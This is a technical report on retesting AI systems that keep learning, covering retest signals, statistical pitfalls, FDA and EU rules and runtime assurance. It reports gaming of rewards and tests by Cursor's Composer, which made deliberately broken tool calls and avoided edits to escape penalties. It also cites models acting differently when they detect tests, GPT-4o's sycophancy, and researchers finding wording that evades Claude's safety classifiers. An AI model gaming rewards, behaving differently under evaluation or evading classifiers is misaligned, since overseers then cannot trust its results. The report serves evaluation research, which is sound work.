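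Average scores can also hide changes. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The later version corrected some of the earlier version's mistakes and made more new ones. Some differences are random, so the evaluator needs to know how much the same version's answers vary between runs. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. Running the March version twice changed 2.8% of the answers, and running the June version twice changed 7.0%, so most of the difference was probably due to the update.

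### Signals for retesting

An operator can't repeat every test after every conversation, so it needs some signal that a retest is due. There are six obvious candidates:

| Signal | What it is good for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Slow changes that nobody is watching | A sudden change before the date |
| Number of updates | Gradual decline during training | A single update that does most of the damage |
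| Distance between old and new weights | Unrecorded changes to the model | Changes to memory, tools or instructions, and small but harmful changes to weights |
| Changed outputs on a fixed test set | Changes in behaviour, whatever part of the system caused them | Anything the test set leaves out |
| Changed internal features | Possibly, early signs that refusals are weakening | Faults outside the features being watched |
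| Changed use | New users, tasks or regions | A system that changes while its use stays the same |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The distance between the two versions' weights is the easiest to calculate but predicts behaviour poorly.

Suppose a model refuses a request when a score is above zero. To get the score, it multiplies each of a million inputs, all either +1 or −1, by its own weight and adds up the results. An update then changes every weight by 0.001. The distance between the old and new weights is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

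√(1,000,000 × 0.001²) = 1

If a million weights each change by 0.001 and every change pushes the score in the same direction, the score moves by 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 1. The weights move the same distance in both cases, but the effect on refusals is about a thousand times larger when the changes are coordinated. Training tends to produce coordinated changes because it adjusts the weights in directions that alter the output efficiently.

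Large changes in weights can also have no effect. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer along with all their connections, many weights change but every answer stays the same. When an agent changes only through its memory, the distance between its old and new weights is zero, however badly it behaves.

Counting updates has a similar weakness. It would have worked reasonably well for the models that declined gradually over 200 training steps, but not for the customer service agent that changed after one refund.

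Checking a model's internal features is more promising in theory. If researchers knew which features produce its refusals, software could check them after every update and perhaps detect a problem before the behaviour changed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says mature tools for this don't exist yet. The chest X-ray experiments described earlier are another reason for caution, because a monitor of internal values raised alarms about changes that had no effect on the classifiers' outputs.

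Outputs on a fixed test set are therefore the best general signal available today. They show behaviour directly, even when the operator can't see the weights. The test can also be run often. *ChatLog* (2023) recorded ChatGPT's answers to the same questions every month and, for some, every day. The operator should count how many individual answers have changed, compare that with the variation between repeated runs, and retest fully if the difference is too large. For an agent, the test has to use a copy of its current memory and tools, or it will miss the changes most likely to matter.

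A fixed test set can't detect changes in how a system is used, so the operator has to monitor use separately. A developer doesn't need monitoring to detect changes it makes deliberately. If it gives an agent a browser, it already knows that tests run without one provide little evidence of what the agent can do online.

### Should evaluations have an expiry date?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes that evaluators report a "validity horizon", meaning how long they expect a result to hold, along with triggers for an earlier retest. It also describes an evaluation of a learning system as having a half-life.

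An expiry date for a safety test result requires no access to the model's weights, is easy for customers to understand, and makes somebody re-examine the system even if every monitor has missed a problem. It also makes the developer responsible for showing that an old result still holds, instead of leaving outsiders to show that it doesn't.

The date is hard to choose because none of the experiments above shows how often changes make a result invalid in a real deployment. If the chance were 2% each week, the probability that a result still held would be about 90% after five weeks and 59% after six months, so an evaluator who wanted 90% confidence would set the limit at five weeks. But a half-life assumes a constant rate, which the experiments mostly don't show. Harmful behaviour rose sharply at the start in the online memory experiments of Zhao and colleagues, while the customer service agent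 behaved well at first and then suddenly got worse.

Brecker and colleagues advise against any fixed validity period that ignores the particular system. Certificates under EU data protection law can last three years if the system doesn't change substantially, and the researchers warn that a similar rule for AI could create a false sense of security. A model that perfectly predicted a bakery's bread roll sales three years ago is probably wrong today, even if nobody has changed it. The researchers would set the period for each system and keep adjusting it as the system's inputs and surroundings change.

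Very short periods have drawbacks too. The experts in that study said the whole system often needs to be reassessed after each round of learning, and that the expense is one of the main reasons companies avoid systems that learn continuously. A company that can't afford the retest may leave an outdated model in place.

An expiry date is most useful as a backstop. A report on CodeBot could state that its results apply to a particular version used by professional programmers, with an empty memory and no internet access. The results would lapse after six months, or earlier if any of those conditions changed. For a version with a growing memory, the report could instead limit how many answers to a fixed test set may change before the results lapse.

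An expired result means only that nobody has checked the system recently, not that it has become unsafe. Suspending a hospital's sepsis alerts because a date had passed could do more harm than the lapse in testing. Freezing learning is a more sensible default for an adaptive system, because it stops the system from moving further from the tested version while evaluators retest it. If a fixed model's surroundings have changed, the operator may instead have to limit the model to the uses that the old test still covers.

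## How can a system that keeps changing be retested reliably?

Evaluators can only test a fixed version of a system, so developers of adaptive systems usually separate learning from serving. Users get a fixed snapshot while another copy keeps learning from what they do, and a new snapshot replaces the old one only after passing its tests. This works, but testing hundreds of snapshots a year creates statistical problems that a single test doesn't have.

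### One retesting cycle

Suppose CodeBot's developer wants to release a version that has learned from the past week's corrections. The cycle has six steps:

1. Fix a snapshot of the whole system, not just the weights, and use that copy in every later step.
2. Run regression and safety tests. Regression tests check that tasks the old version could do still work. Safety tests cover refusals, insecure code and anything else that must not get worse.
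3. Compare the snapshot with a reference version. Both should run with the same tools and scoring, since an old score may reflect an old test setup.
4. Run it in shadow on live requests.
5. Release it to a few users as a canary.
6. Widen access or revert, following limits that the developer set before it saw any results.

The live steps matter because prepared questions go out of date. O'Reilly's *Continual Learning and Test in Production* argues that a fixed test set isn't enough for a model retrained to keep up with a changing environment. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) makes a similar case for medical AI, which is used in hospitals that differ from each other, and recommends repeating validation during deployment.

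A model is also less likely to mistake real requests for a test. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, a research lead at the coding company Cursor, says that models sometimes detect that they are in a fake environment and behave differently there. His remark is about training and isn't a measurement, but it makes the scenario in which CodeBot learns to recognise its evaluators more plausible.

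### Cursor's live updates

Cursor has described its own version of this cycle in some detail. All the figures are the company's own.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The training is reinforcement learning, with rewards that depend on whether programmers accept the suggestions. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average:

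0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

This method needs data from the version it is training, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can calculate the next update. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain's post does not describe any test of each checkpoint before release.

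The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they probably accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement for the programmer, but these figures don't measure whether the accepted code was correct or secure.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a more careful process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. It then runs the new version through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, and deploys it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release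 nearly five versions a day.

Cursor also ran A/B tests for Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also doesn't mention a shadow run or a separate safety test, or say what counts as a "significant" regression.

Composer learned to exploit its reward in at least two ways. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the agent had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

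Live feedback can't replace safety tests, because it catches only faults that users notice and dislike. GPT-4o's users often liked its flattery, and a programmer can accept insecure code without spotting the flaw. Jackson and colleagues do have some grounds for arguing that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, where real users notice when the work isn't done. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and Cursor reports that simulated tasks caused unexpected cheating in its later model, Composer 2.5.

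Cursor credits monitoring rather than its pre-release tests with catching the drop in editing. That is plausible because each version may have edited only slightly less than the one before.

### Small losses that add up

An update passes a non-inferiority test if it performs no more than a set margin below a reference version. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and the reference is always the previous version. CodeBot starts by solving 90% of its test tasks, and each update lowers that by one point. Every update passes, but after ten of them CodeBot solves only 80%. If each update had been compared with the original version and the measurements were exact, the third would have failed at 87%.

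Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for software that diagnoses patients. To be acceptable, an update had to improve sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) without lowering the other by more than five points.

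They compared several automatic approval policies. In one simulation, each proposed update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, and the two measures took turns. In another, the proposed models improved for 15 rounds, then alternately declined and improved every ten rounds. The table gives the average sensitivity at the end:

| Policy | What it compares an update with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
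|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Allows no updates | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | Nothing, and approves everything | Not reported | 71.1% |
| Reset | The latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Baseline | The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| BAC | Every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | Every approved version | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset, which always used the latest version as its reference, lost about seven points over roughly nine approved updates. Baseline, which compared each update only with the original, prevented that decline but did badly in the other simulation. It approved about 42 updates, many of them worse than versions already in use, because they still compared well with a weak original. So comparing only with the original isn't enough once a system has improved. A developer that can't compare each update with every approved version could compare it with the original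 and the best version so far.

The BAC ("bad approval count") policy limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses up part of that allowance, which becomes available again as the window moves on. BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios") also gives the developer more allowance when a new version proves better than the current benchmark.

Because these policies are cautious, good updates take longer to reach patients. In a simulation where every proposal was four points better than the current version on both measures, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% under BAC, compared with 79.0% under a policy that approved everything.

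The bigger weakness is drift, and it is a serious one because drift is one of the main reasons to update a model. When conditions changed so much that the better of two models later became the worse one, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for keeping the original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data follow the same distribution throughout.

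Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between. That schedule may suit a blood test, but a coding agent that changes every five hours could go through about 3,500 versions in that time, so it would need a full review much more often.

### Twenty chances to pass

Even with the right reference version, a bad update sometimes passes by luck. In a test at the 5% level, an update that is exactly bad enough to be unacceptable still has a 5% chance of passing. Suppose a developer submits 20 such updates, perhaps by adjusting a rejected one and trying again, and tests each on fresh cases. The chance that at least one passes is:

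1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Worse updates pass less often, so this is close to a worst case. But at Cursor's fastest pace, 20 updates would take just over four days.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Testing each of the 20 updates at the 0.25% level keeps the total risk at or below 5%. A system updated every five hours would have about 1,750 updates in a year, and each would have to be tested at about the 0.003% level. The developer would then need more test cases or would have to reject many good updates.

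A limit per window, as in BAC, is less strict because it accepts that some bad updates will eventually get through. This is reasonable if the developer can detect and reverse them quickly, but it would be a poor choice for a system whose mistakes are irreversible.

### Reusing the same test

Fresh test cases are expensive, so developers reuse old ones, which can inflate the scores. Suppose a developer has 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 90%, and scores each on the same 500 cases. By luck, some versions will score above 90% and others below. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average. The developer picks it and reports a 2.5-point improvement that doesn't exist.

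Retesting becomes less reliable when each result influences the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, demonstrated this with randomly assigned labels, which no model could truly predict with more than 50% accuracy. They used 10,000 cases for training and held out another 10,000 for testing. Each case had 10,000 attributes, and they looked for attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of these attributes scored over 63% on the holdout set. Each attribute was slightly correlated with the holdout labels by chance, and combining hundreds of these correlations made the classifier look useful.

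Their remedy, the reusable holdout, puts software between the developer and the hidden cases. Suppose the developer wants to know a new version's accuracy:

1. The developer estimates the accuracy from data it is free to study.
2. The software calculates the accuracy on the hidden holdout and compares the two.
3. If they roughly agree, it returns the developer's own estimate, which reveals only that they agree.
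4. If they don't, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one correction from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise added to the answers keeps any single case from influencing them much, so the developer can't gradually learn the holdout's peculiarities. The idea comes from differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics without revealing much about any individual. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, says that the number of permitted uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the size would allow about four times as many uses.

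In the experiment with random labels, the reusable holdout prevented the false 63% result. But the experiment used looser settings than the proof requires, because the guarantee needs a lot of data.

A simpler option is to tell the developer only whether an update passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) show in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* that even this leaks information. Their simulated developer tried 50 updates on the same 100 cases, and every update made the model worse. When an update passed, the developer pushed further in the same direction. Without any correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one inferior update in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks cases, appeared from the test to have risen by at least 0.02, but it had actually fallen by 0.025.

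Correcting for this is hard because each update the developer tries depends on which earlier ones passed. A sequence of fifteen pass-or-fail tests can therefore branch into 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 possible tests. A standard Bonferroni correction covers all of them. In a simulation with mostly good updates, it approved an average of only two, while the best alternative approved 5.5. Whenever an update passed, this alternative method moved that update's share of the permitted error to later tests. It also accounted for how closely the updates resembled a plan the developer had written in advance.

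In practice, benchmarks seem to survive reuse better than these examples suggest. One reason, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), is that models trained on the same benchmark often make very similar predictions. In the example of 20 equal versions, similar mistakes would give similar scores, so the best score would overstate accuracy less.

*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes attacks on four language model benchmarks that produced inflated scores and false winners even when the leaderboard revealed only new records. This challenges many researchers' belief that a test can be reused fairly safely if the leaderboard reacts only to clear improvements on the previous best. The attacks were deliberate, and most developers aren't trying to fool themselves, but an automated search that keeps whatever scores highest can exploit a test without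 anyone intending it.

Hardt says a company's internal benchmark for checking improvements before deployment may become unreliable. Cursor could run the same tests on Composer more than a hundred times a month. The risk is modest if Cursor uses them only to block bad versions, and much higher if engineers tune the training to raise the scores.

A developer can reduce the risk by keeping one set of cases hidden, reporting only pass or fail, and regularly replacing old cases with recent ones. A developer with too few cases for that can follow *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), which splits the cases repeatedly and uses separate evidence to choose a version and to calculate its final score.

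### How many cases does a retest need?

Suppose the old and new versions both have a true accuracy of 90%, and the developer wants to show that the new one is no more than two points worse. It uses a one-sided test at the 5% level and wants 80% power, which means that an equally good version should pass 80% of the time. If each version gets its own independent cases, the number per version is about:

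(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 2,780

The figure 1.645 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.842 from the 80% power. At that power, one in five equally good updates would still fail. An expert who needs two minutes to mark each answer would take about 93 hours per version. A one-point margin would need four times as many cases.

Showing that failures are rare takes far more tests. The arithmetic is the same as for checking a repair. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, the developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 47,000 tests in total to support the same claim.

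| What the developer wants to show | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One update is no more than two points worse | 2,780 per version |
| The same, with a correction for 20 updates | 6,000 per version |
| The same, with a correction for 1,750 updates | 10,700 per version |
| The failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 without a failure |

Correcting for repeated testing across 1,750 updates instead of one multiplies the cases needed per version by less than four. The greater difficulty is finding fresh cases for every update. At 10,700 cases per version, a year of new versions would need nearly 19 million, not counting those for the reference version.

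Some measurements are easy to get in these quantities. If Cursor released a new Tab model to 1% of its traffic, the model would receive 2,780 requests in about a minute. They wouldn't all be independent, because many would come from the same programmers, but Cursor could still measure acceptance very quickly. Tests that need an expert, a long task or a rare event are the difficult ones. If an agent takes ten minutes per task, 30,000 tasks take 5,000 hours, or five hours with 1,000 copies running at once.

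Time is as much of a constraint as money. If testing takes a week and a new version is released every five hours, the result will describe a version more than 30 releases old. More testing won't fix this unless releases wait for it.

### Slower, paired and sequential tests

The most direct solution is to release less often. With weekly releases, the developer makes about 52 decisions a year instead of 1,750 and can devote more resources to each. Combining changes also makes small losses easier to detect. Ten one-point losses released as one update produce a ten-point drop, which any reasonable test would catch. But users wait longer for repairs, and a good change can hide a bad one in the same release. GitHub works at a slower pace on a feature similar to Tab and describes only several major model updates since the feature's launch.

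Slower releases conflict with Cursor's training method, which relies on fresh data from the current version. Jackson and colleagues say that training on an older version's data would be harder and would make the model more likely to optimise a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Paired tests reduce the number of cases by giving both versions the same ones. Only the cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong can separate them. If the two versions are equally accurate overall but differ in this way on 4% of cases, the calculation becomes:

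(1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 620

That is less than a quarter of 2,780, and both versions can share the cases. Pairing works best for small updates, where few answers change, so it suits frequent releases. It helps less if the model's answers vary widely between runs. A shadow run can provide pairs from live traffic.

Sequential tests let the developer look at results as they arrive and stop early. The developer can't repeat an ordinary 5% test after every batch, because each look gives the system another chance to pass by luck. With five evenly spaced looks, for example, the developer could test at about the 1.7% level each time to keep the overall risk of a lucky pass at 5%. Testing ends sooner when the result is clear and takes longest for versions close to the margin.

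For rare failures, a sequential test rejects bad versions quickly but can't approve good ones any faster than a fixed-length test. Suppose a version passes only after 30,000 tests without a failure. A version that fails once in 1,000 tasks will be rejected after about 1,000 tests on average, while a safe version still has to complete all 30,000.

A developer could combine these methods by releasing updates at two speeds. Volunteers would get a new version every few hours after a quick paired test, which would keep fresh data coming in. Everyone else would get a new version every week or two, after full safety tests and a comparison with both the original and the best version so far. This would probably work for Tab, where even 1% of traffic is four million requests a day. It may be harder for Composer, because each update uses billions of tokens, more than a small group of volunteers might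 produce.

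## Can future changes be approved in advance?

A regulator can approve changes to a system in advance if the developer can specify them and explain how it will test each one. This suits medical software with a narrow task. It is much harder for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list everything its users will ask or every way it might fail. Two technical designs are meant to work without such a list. One limits how far a system may differ from the version evaluators tested, and the other puts simple, fixed safeguards around a component that can keep learning.

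### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A significant change generally requires a new application, which is slow for software that its manufacturer wants to retrain every few months.

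Since December 2022, US law has allowed an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its future changes when it applies to sell the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again. The current advice is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. As Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025), a plan has three parts, the same three as in the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance:

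1. The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also covers how often updates will happen, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the pass mark for each change in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, both alone and combined with the others.

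The protocol is the most demanding part. The FDA wants test data that is kept separate from the training data and generally collected at different sites. The manufacturer must compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against bio-creep, the build-up of small performance losses. It must also check features that the change was not supposed to affect.

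The impact assessment matters because changes that are harmless on their own can cause problems together. Suppose one update makes a heart monitor more sensitive and another lets it accept signals from a cheaper, noisier sensor. Each might pass its own test, but together they could set off constant false alarms.

### Which changes qualify?

The FDA names three kinds of change that may be suitable: better measured performance, new sources or types of input, and certain changes in use, such as serving a particular group within the population the device already covers. The changes must be specific and testable, and should maintain or improve the device's safety or effectiveness. They can't alter its intended use. Its hypothetical examples show how narrow the permission is:

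| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | A claim to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software | Two more smartphones with good enough cameras | A heat-sensing camera, or a version for patients to use themselves |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
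| Shoulder ultrasound assistant | More accurate detection of abnormalities | A claim of better performance in a subset of children |

In the ventilator example, the plan listed the change, but the manufacturer could not test it as it had promised. A new application will probably be needed if the plan doesn't include the change or the manufacturer didn't follow the protocol. Changing the plan itself will usually also require one.

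A related rule stops unreviewed changes from becoming the standard for other products. Many devices reach the US market because their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, the manufacturer of the new device must compare it with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. The updated version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

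### Testing an update to a patient monitor

The intensive-care monitor reads signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer plans to retrain it on more data. To pass, the new version must significantly reduce false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable episodes it detects) must not fall below the original's by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 92% of episodes and the margin is three percentage points.

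The manufacturer runs both versions on the same 1,000 episodes. The original detects 920. The new version misses 30 of those but catches 20 that the original missed, so it detects 910, a loss of one point. The standard error of that difference is:

√(30 + 20 − 10²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0071, or 0.71 points

At the usual one-sided 5% level, the loss could plausibly be as large as 1 + 1.645 × 0.71, or about 2.2 points, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer can install the update, revise the label, tell users and record the change. With the same percentages but only 200 episodes, the loss could plausibly be as large as about 3.6 points, and the update would fail.

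The margin in this example is measured only from the original device. The plan also needs a pass mark for the comparison with the last modified version, or a later update could undo an earlier improvement and still pass.

If an update fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the result and leave the update out. It may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted results file. This exception is reasonable, but a manufacturer that readily finds such causes will give a bad update extra chances to pass by luck. Installing a failed update would generally put the device in violation of federal law, and the FDA could ask a court to stop its sale or have it seized.

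### Automatic updates, and how many plans exist

The FDA is willing to consider plans in which software installs changes itself. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a transcript of a webinar on the 2024 edition of the guidance, Nicholas Petrick confirms that the plans can cover devices that learn continuously. His colleague Amir Khan adds that the plans can cover generative AI, but that the guidance has no specific recommendations for it.

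The FDA suggests that manufacturers set boundaries for automatic updates. For example, a patient monitor might adjust its alarm threshold for each ward, but only between two fixed values. The manufacturer could test the whole range before the device goes on sale. That would be impossible if the monitor could retrain all its weights in each hospital.

Few manufacturers have used the plans so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity, but the plans are optional, and some manufacturers may not expect to make changes big enough to need one. The figure also covers the first half of 2023,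 when none of the devices in the study received a plan.

Outsiders can't always see what the FDA agreed to. Only 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements the researchers looked for: the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the manufacturer will notify users. The plans are likely to remain important, because the FDA recently refused to exempt computer-aided detection devices from review. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* interprets that refusal as reaffirming the plans.

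There seems to be no public example of an authorised device that learns continuously in use. Healthcare Dive described the AI devices on the market in December 2024 as locked. That may have changed since, and Eglovitch doesn't say how many of the 43 plans involve automatic rather than manual updates. The FDA is willing to consider continuous learning, but that isn't evidence that any device that uses it has passed review.

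### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. Under Article 43(4), a provider must repeat its conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

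For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) also exempts changes to the system and its performance from a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its technical documentation. Suppose a credit-scoring system learns every week from borrowers' repayments. Its provider could document the inputs it will use, the limits on its error rates and the tests it must pass each week. Updates that met these conditions would not need a new assessment. The system would need one if the provider started using applicants' social media posts without having planned to and this affected the system's compliance.

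Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. The credit-scoring system gets repayment data only from people who received a loan. If it wrongly rejects most applicants from one region, it will collect little evidence that they would have repaid, and training on more data may make the mistake worse. Providers have to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any remaining loops. The lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and add their repayment records to the training data.

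The main difference from the FDA's system is that providers can often approve their own plans for future changes. For credit scoring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, with no outside reviewer. This makes updating easier, but the exemption is then only as reliable as the provider's judgment.

None of these duties applies yet. After this year's postponement, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

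### Learned and learning AI in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes between learned and learning AI. Learned AI is trained before it enters service and then stays fixed, while learning AI keeps changing in operation. If engineers retrain a model every month and freeze it again before installing it, each version is learned AI, even though the service as a whole adapts.

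The distinction is useful because inspectors can test the exact version of a learned system that will fly. If 200 aircraft each learned from their own flights, there would soon be 200 versions, none identical to the one inspectors tested. The FAA favours an incremental approach, starting with simpler uses of AI to gain experience.

However, keeping everything fixed also prevents useful changes. A flight controller that adapts to a damaged wing might save an aircraft that a fixed controller would lose. NASA tested neural-network flight controls on a modified F-15 in the 2000s partly for this reason.

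### Limiting how far a system can drift

A regulator could also approve any change that keeps a system close enough to the tested version. The limit should apply to the system's outputs rather than its weights, because tiny coordinated changes to the weights can have large effects.

Let *P*₀(*y*|*x*) be the tested model's probability of giving answer *y* to request *x*, and *P*₁(*y*|*x*) the current model's. A strict drift limit would be:

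*P*₁(*y*|*x*) ≤ *c* × *P*₀(*y*|*x*) for every answer *y*

Summing both sides over all harmful answers shows that the chance of a harmful answer to that request can grow by at most a factor of *c*. If *c* is 1.5 and the tested model answers a request harmfully 0.1% of the time, the current model will do so at most 0.15% of the time. The bound holds even if nobody has worked out which answers are harmful, which is the best argument for a drift limit.

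Such a strict limit leaves a language model almost no room to learn. The probability of a 500-token answer is the product of 500 token probabilities, so a factor of 1.5, spread evenly, lets each token become only about 0.08% more likely. Harmless memories would also break the limit. A model tested with an empty memory would almost never begin a letter with "Dear Ms Okafor" unless someone gave it the name, but an assistant that has learned its customer's name should do so routinely.

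A looser limit could apply to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure from the CUSUM example, which averages over all answers. Developers already use it during reinforcement learning to keep a model near its starting point. But because it is an average, it can stay small even when the probability of a rare answer changes a lot. With a limit of 0.02 on the divergence of *P*₁ from *P*₀, the chance of a harmful answer could still rise from 0.1% to about 1.2%.

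Either limit has to be measured from the tested version. If it were measured from the previous week's version, ten weekly increases by a factor of 1.5 would make harmful answers nearly 58 times as likely. Drift limits are also a poor choice when the world changes quickly, because a fraud detector that must stay close to last year's version will miss new kinds of fraud. They make most sense for a stable task with short outputs, such as deciding whether to sound an alarm.

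### A fixed boundary around a learning component

Aircraft engineers can also use runtime assurance. They certify a boundary that the aircraft must not cross, a simple monitor that checks how close the aircraft is to it, and a backup controller that takes over before the aircraft crosses it. The learning component can then change as often as its developer likes, because engineers don't have to prove that it is safe. The computer scientist Lui Sha described an influential early version, the Simplex architecture, and ASTM International's standard F3269 covers the use of runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft.

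Suppose a learning autopilot flies a small survey aircraft that must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. It is descending at 20 metres per second. The monitor and backup controller together take up to 1.1 seconds to respond, and the backup can then slow the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The altitude reading may be wrong by 15 metres. The monitor has to intervene at a height of:

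50 + 15 + (20 × 1.1) + 20²/(2 × 5) = 127 metres

This assumes that the descent stays steady during the 1.1 seconds, but an autopilot that has learned something dangerous might steepen it. If it could increase the descent rate by 5 metres per second every second, the aircraft would be descending at 25.5 metres per second when the backup took over, and the monitor would have to intervene at about 155 metres. The engineers have to design for the worst the autopilot could do, but they can do that without knowing what it has learned.

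The US Air Force uses a similar design to protect F-16 fighters from their pilots' mistakes. If the jet is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, an automatic system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out during a hard turn over Arizona.

This approach lets a regulator inspect a small, fixed program once instead of checking a large model after every update. But the guarantee covers only the hazards that the engineers included, so a system that avoids the ground may still pull up into another aircraft. The guarantee also holds only if the learning component cannot alter the monitor or the readings the monitor depends on. It does not cover performance, so an autopilot can stay safely above 50 metres and still do the survey very badly.

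### Does any of this work for a language model?

An FDA-style plan depends on knowing what to test. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update did well on most of the company's tests because none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The update would probably have qualified under a change control plan based on those tests. Such a plan also doesn't cover unplanned abilities. If retraining unexpectedly enables the patient monitor to predict instability, the manufacturer has to apply again before claiming that ability. Large updates to a language model can change many abilities at once, so a strict plan would cover very few of these updates and a vague one would approve almost anything.

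A drift limit doesn't require a list of uses, but it only keeps the current model close to the tested one, and nobody knows how the tested model would respond to most requests. If evaluators missed a dangerous weakness in the tested model, the limit would preserve it. A limit loose enough to permit useful learning may also be too loose to prevent rare harms. It could still help between full evaluations, by showing that a small repair has not changed much else.

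Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Fable 5 resemble runtime assurance. Classifiers act as the monitor, and a weaker model handles the requests they block. But classifying a request depends on its meaning, which is much harder to determine than an altitude, and people deliberately look for wording that gets past the classifiers. Amazon's researchers found such wording within days of the release.

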